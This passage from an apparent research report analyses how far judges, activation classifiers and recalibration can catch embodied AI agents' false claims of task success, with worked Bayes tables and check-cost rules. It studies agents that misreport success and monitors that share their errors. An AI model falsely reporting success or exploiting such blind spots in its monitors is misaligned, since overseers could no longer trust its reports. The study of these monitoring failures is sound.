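Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true success claims and 10% of false ones. Its approval means different things for different agents. The table applies Bayes' rule to 1,000 claims from an agent whose claims are true 19% of the time, like Claude Sonnet 4's on VIGIL's goal tasks, and 1,000 from one whose claims are true 67% of the time, like Gemini 3.1 Pro's:

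| | 19% of claims true | 67% of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 171 of 190 | 603 of 670 |
| False claims accepted | 81 of 810 | 33 of 330 |
| Accepted claims that are true | 171 / 252 = 68% | 603 / 636 = 95% |

With the same judge, about one in three of the first agent's accepted claims would be false, compared with one in 20 of the second agent's. With Guardian's error rates, 53% of the first agent's accepted claims and 11% of the second's would be false.

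These figures are too optimistic if the agent and the judge make the same mistakes. Developers usually measure a judge's false acceptances on failures of all kinds, but the only failures the judge sees in this example are ones the agent has reported as successes. Misleading images are more common among those than among failures in general.

Suppose that in a third of the false claims, the images look exactly like a success. The judge then accepts 90% of those, as it does with true successes, and 10% of the rest:

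| | 19% of claims true | 67% of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading false claims accepted | 243 of 270 | 99 of 110 |
| Other false claims accepted | 54 of 540 | 22 of 220 |
| Accepted claims that are true | 171 / 468 = 37% | 603 / 724 = 83% |

FailBench shows that different models share mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma each misjudged about a quarter of the attempts. Both were wrong on 27% of the attempts that at least one misjudged, about twice the share expected if their errors were independent. When Gemma was wrong, Gemini was also wrong roughly 44% of the time, compared with 26% overall. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored only 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much.

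An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by testing the judge on the agent's own false claims, as Bai and colleagues did in RUIBench.

Bedi ran a similar test on a simulated robot's success flags, 68% of which were correct in the peg-insertion task. A detector using the position and visible size of the object in the final image caught 94% of the false flags and kept 99% of the true ones. A detector using only joint movements caught 65% of the false flags and kept 81% of the true ones. At those rates, 97% of the flags that passed the visual check would be correct, compared with 83% for the joint check.

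The robot set its flags from joint data, so the camera gave the visual detector evidence the robot had not used. A judge that receives the same frames as a VIGIL agent has no such extra evidence. The detector was trained on the same task, in a simulator without sensor noise, so 94% is a best case.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A judge works from the same observations as the agent. A classifier on the agent's internal activity instead uses the numbers the model computes while it works, which may contain signs of trouble that the agent does not report.

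Mammen and colleagues tested this approach in nine settings, combining three open-weight models with three environments. None was embodied. The agents wrote Linux commands, database queries or Python programs. The main method works as follows:

1. Each time the agent finishes writing an action, record the activations in the model's last layer.
2. Average these records over the episode, leaving out the command that submits the answer.
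3. Reduce the average to 64 numbers that capture most of the variation between episodes.
4. Use episodes with known outcomes to train a simple classifier that turns those numbers into a probability of success.

A second method measures how the activations change from one stage of the episode to the next.

The first method had the best AUROC and Brier score in eight of the nine settings, and the second method had the best of both in the ninth. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.14 higher than the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The internal methods were better at telling successes from failures than at predicting probabilities that matched how often the agent succeeded, and they had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in only three settings.

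The first method records activations just before each action takes effect, so it would need a change before it could check an embodied agent's final report. If the agent's last action is a click on the refrigerator, the record ends before the next image shows whether the door moved. An evaluator could instead record the activations after the agent has processed that image, or while it writes the report. The results from the nine settings don't show how well this would work.

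New surroundings can also make a classifier less accurate. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each classifier in the same environment. In their review of failure detectors for robots, Navasardyan and colleagues note that classifiers trained on internal activity lose accuracy with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions.

The most immediate obstacle is access to the models' internals. Matsnev points out that companies usually don't expose these when they offer a model only through an online interface. An outside evaluator could apply the method to VIGIL's 16 open-weight models, but only the developers could apply it to Gemini, GPT, Claude or Doubao.

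### Recalibrating stated confidence

Recalibration leaves the agent alone and corrects the probabilities it states. The evaluator collects claims with known outcomes, finds how often claims at each level were true, and fits a rule that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. Platt scaling, a common choice, uses two fitted numbers, *a* and *c*:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + c

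The rule multiplies the log-odds of the stated probability *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by *a* and adds *c* to get the corrected log-odds. Suppose an agent's claims at 90% were true 60% of the time, and its claims at 70% were true 40% of the time. The rule fits both if *a* is 0.60 and *c* is −0.91. When the agent next states 80%, the corrected probability is 48%.

Like the corrections in earlier sections, Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps the claims in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. If the agent states 90% confidence in its success for both an open refrigerator and a closed one, both claims receive the same corrected value. An evaluator can separate some claims by fitting one rule for refrigerators and another for microwaves, but that improvement comes from knowing the task, not from the agent's confidence.

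The correction also depends on the conditions under which the evaluator fitted it:

- **The tasks change.** Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its attempts, and its corrected claims at 80% are true 80% of the time. In a kitchen with stiffer doors, it succeeds in only a fifth of its attempts. If the images are as informative as before, the odds on those claims fall from 4 to 1 to even, so only 50% of them are true.
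- **The camera changes.** From a lower position, an open and a closed door may look more alike. The agent's 80% then reflects weaker evidence, and adjusting for the success rate won't repair it.
- **The model changes.** A new version may say 95% where the old one said 80%, so the old rule no longer fits.

RoboJev shows the effect in practice. Its developer calibrated the judge's probabilities on validation data. The judge's ECE was 0.032 on the familiar robot but 0.148 in unfamiliar labs. Its probabilities in those labs were often too low, so lowering them further as a general precaution would have made the error worse. They still had some value, with a Brier score of 0.162, better than the 0.245 from always predicting the actual success rate.

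Josef Chen suggests using labelled episodes from a new setting to choose the threshold for that setting. If the true share of correct claims at one confidence level is near 80%, even checking 50 of them estimates that share only to within about 11 percentage points either way.

### When another check is worth its cost

No check is free. A second look takes time, and a judge sometimes rejects a true claim, which sends the robot back to do a finished job. Suppose a further check would certainly reveal a false claim. It is worth making when:

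chance that the claim is false × cost of acting on a false claim > cost of the check

Suppose one robot claims to have switched off a lamp and another claims to have switched off a stove. Sending either robot back to check costs 10 cents. A lamp left on wastes 50 cents, while a stove left on causes $5,000 of damage on average. These amounts are invented.

| | Lamp | Stove |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if 33% of claims are false | 16.5 cents | $1,650 |
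| Expected loss if 5% of claims are false | 2.5 cents | $250 |
| Check if the chance of a false claim exceeds | 20% | 0.002% |

If a third of the robot's claims are false, both the lamp and the stove are worth checking. If a judge has accepted the claim, and 95% of accepted claims are true, only the stove is still worth checking.

Real checks miss some false claims and reject some true ones. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, *d* the share of false claims that the check catches, and *r* the share of true claims that it rejects. The check is then worth making when:

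p × d × cost of a false claim > cost of the check + (1 − p) × r × cost of a needless repeat

This favours starting with a cheap judge. RoboJev costs about 19 cents per 1,000 judgements, excluding video handling. For the lamp, a judge that catches 90% of false claims saves about 15 cents per claim. If it also rejects 10% of true claims, and each of those rejections causes a needless trip costing 10 cents, the trips add less than one cent per claim. Even if misleading images reduce the share of false claims it catches to 63%, the judge saves about 10 cents per claim.

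For the stove, a second judge that sees the same frames would add little, because the same frame may mislead both. A heat sensor would be a better check, since it does not depend on how the knob looks.

The rule also shows when miscalibration does harm. If the lamp robot states 99% confidence but only 67% of such claims are true, its user calculates an expected loss of half a cent and skips a check that was worth making. The stove robot's user would calculate an expected loss of $50 instead of $1,650 but would check in either case.
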